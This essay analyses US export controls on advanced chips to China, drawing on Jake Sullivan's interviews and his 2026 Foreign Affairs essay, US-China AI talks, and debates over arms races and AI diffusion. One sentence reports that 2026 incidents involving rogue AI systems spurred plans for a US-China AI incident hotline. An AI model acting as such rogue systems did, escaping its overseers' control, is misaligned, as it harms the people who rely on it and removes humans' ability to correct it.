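In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders decided to fight while they still could. Labenz asked Sullivan whether China's leaders would feel similarly cornered if they lost access to chips, which everyone was calling the new oil. Sullivan replied that the people who make this argument also tend to say the controls don't work. He thought Beijing largely believed its own claim that it would soon make better chips. He also said that withholding the best chips was much less severe than a full oil embargo, and that he had seen no sign that China had decided to go to war over chips.

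Sullivan is right about the record so far and that the oil analogy exaggerates. His point about the supposed contradiction is weaker, because a control can fail to stop a rival and still convince it that worse is coming. The NonZero Newsletter suggests that China may find the chip restrictions more threatening than American policymakers realise, and that countries have started wars after misjudging each other in this way. Sullivan bases his confidence on what China has done, which is only partial evidence of what its leaders fear.

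Labenz also complained that the purpose of the controls kept growing. Supporters had first wanted to deny China advanced military uses, then the ability to train the best models. Now they hoped to have ten times as many AI "workers" as China, which sounded to him like denying ordinary Chinese people benefits such as an AI doctor. Sullivan said the United States was "absolutely not" trying to do that and he did not expect it to happen. He added that military-civil fusion made it impossible to sell China chips for civilian use only. His account of the intention is credible, but the controls could still have that effect, because when chips are scarce, medical and military uses compete for the same supply.

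Sullivan's principles also create a difficulty if both countries apply them. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States should stay in the lead and should make sure no other country gets so far ahead that it can threaten Americans who have no defence. If China adopts the second principle, it has to prevent the lead that the United States is trying to build. Labenz asked whether both sides would have to renounce strategic dominance to avoid an arms race, especially since nobody can inspect a data centre from space as they can a missile silo. Sullivan conceded that his answer would sound evasive, but said he preferred ambiguity for now because nobody yet understood what powerful AI would be like.

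Amodei's version of the lead has an end point. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that democracies use their advantage to persuade rivals to stop competing with them and share the benefits of AI instead. Labenz thought this amounted to regime change, which Sullivan said should not be American policy. Sullivan expects to live beside the present Chinese government indefinitely and calls competition a "chronic condition". His view is more realistic, but it doesn't include a point at which the United States could stop trying to widen the gap.

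It is hard to tell whether the aim has sped up the race. Amodei says the racing begins when the United States is not ahead, while critics of the aim say a large lead makes China race harder. Both may be true, since a lead that reassures the American government can also alarm China's. The controls did push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, and China has copied the use of export controls. In October 2025 it claimed authority over products made anywhere in the world if they contained as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, which Froman called a "big square, great wall" policy. But this followed months of Trump's tariffs, so Sullivan's aim can be only partly to blame. American companies would also be spending heavily to beat each other even if China had no AI industry.

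### Talks while the controls tightened

Seeking a lead did not make cooperation with China on AI impossible, but the Biden administration made only a little progress. In November 2023, four weeks after BIS banned the H800, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with Chhabra as one of the leaders of the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no agreement, and the two sides did not meet in that format again before Biden left office.

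On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told The Wire China that this was the first time an American and a Chinese leader had addressed a concrete AI risk together. He also called it "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and said it took a year to persuade Beijing. BIS issued its ban on high-bandwidth memory sixteen days after the meeting.

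Controls and cooperation can therefore coexist, at least on something this easy. The statement required no new concession from the United States, since Biden had three weeks earlier forbidden his agencies to remove humans from such decisions. It involved no inspections and did not limit how either country developed AI. An agreement to slow down would require China to accept its current position, which is much harder for the United States to ask for while trying to push China further back.

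The chip rules were only part of the reason for the slow progress. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have agreed to more if the United States had eased the chip rules.

Sullivan says powerful AI could lead to a modern kind of arms control, and recalls that the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union while both were building weapons. That precedent supports talking to a rival during a contest, but the main treaties of the period capped both countries' arsenals, and each side had to stop pursuing an unlimited advantage in the weapons concerned. Sullivan also argues that a stronger technological position gives the United States more leverage for agreements on risk. This is true only if the government is willing to trade away some of that position. A president who insists on the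 largest possible lead can't offer to loosen the chip limits in return for inspections of Chinese data centres.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, made a similar complaint about Amodei, who wants China to cooperate on the pace of AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. The complaint has some merit, though China has its own reasons to cooperate if it fears losing control of AI. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw an opportunity for cooperation because AI was developing faster and there had been recent incidents with rogue AI systems. Around the time of a Chinese state visit that September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By then Trump had allowed sales of the H200, which fits the view that looser controls make agreement easier. But the incidents had also made the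 danger more visible, and either the looser controls or the incidents could explain the progress.

### Inventing AI and using it

A lead in the most advanced models may also be the wrong lead to seek. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen less by dominating new industries than by spreading technologies such as electricity through their whole economies. On this view, a country with slightly worse models can become more powerful than its rival if its factories, hospitals and offices use them more.

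Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the contest has no single finish line. The United States and China compete over the best models, computing power, worldwide use of their technology, and AI in robots, factories and weapons, and leading in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks each country will most likely lead in some of them. Froman notes that China installed about 295,000 robots in its factories in 2024, nearly nine times as many as the United States. Chinese industry can often run them with small AI applications that need far less computing power than a leading chatbot.

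Buchanan, who favors the largest possible lead, shares the worry behind the 2024 memorandum that the armed forces would adopt AI too slowly. He compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany used more effectively at the start of the Second.

These are good arguments against making the best model the goal, but weaker ones against seeking a lead in computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that the more widely companies and security agencies adopt AI, the more computing power they need. A camera that inspects car parts can run on a small local chip, but a million office workers with AI assistants need data centres. The chip controls could therefore slow adoption considerably in Chinese offices but only a little in factories, where China is strongest.

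### Sullivan's essay of 2026

Sullivan (2026) took up most of these points in *The Tech High Ground*, published in Foreign Affairs that spring. He wrote that Americans tend to see the competition as a race to a finish line, and called this view "misleading and counterproductive" because the contest "has no end date". He argued that China had concentrated on production, scale and control of vital materials while the United States concentrated on breakthroughs. He now wanted the United States to have advantages in all of these at once. He cited Ding on the need to spread inventions through the economy, and wrote that the United States would have failed if it pulled ahead on some measure without making its people safer or better off.

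He set out four kinds of "high ground" for the country to hold: a strong base of technology and industry, armed forces that adapt quickly, worldwide use of American digital technology, and a stable relationship with China. The last is a change of emphasis from the 2022 speech, in which he praised export controls for imposing costs on an adversary. In the essay he made cooperation a core part of technology strategy and warned against going too far towards either competition or cooperation.

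He still supported the chip controls, however. He wrote that relaxing them would mean "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" of the United States and its allies, and again recommended a small yard with a high fence. He called for a "sustainable" lead in AI. He did not repeat the phrase about the largest possible lead, but he did not withdraw it or name a smaller lead that would be enough.

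The essay therefore differs from the 2022 speech less than its language suggests. In 2022 Sullivan spoke of maintaining a lead, which is a continuing task, and did not use the image of a finish line. He came closer to that image in the summer of 2025, when he said he wanted the United States to win the race to develop powerful AI first. The main change is that he now treats a lead in chips as one of several advantages and judges the whole strategy by what it does for Americans.

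The idea of an endless contest also weakens the best argument for a maximal lead. That argument assumes a short period in which a few months' advantage could become decisive, so that the United States can accept lost sales and strained alliances until it is over. If the competition lasts for decades, those problems continue while Chinese factories improve, and the United States has a greater need for allies, trade and agreements with Beijing. Sullivan reasonably takes both possibilities seriously, but they call for different policies. A government that expects the decisive period to come by 2030 should tighten the controls now, while one that expects a long contest should decide how large a lead it can sustain.
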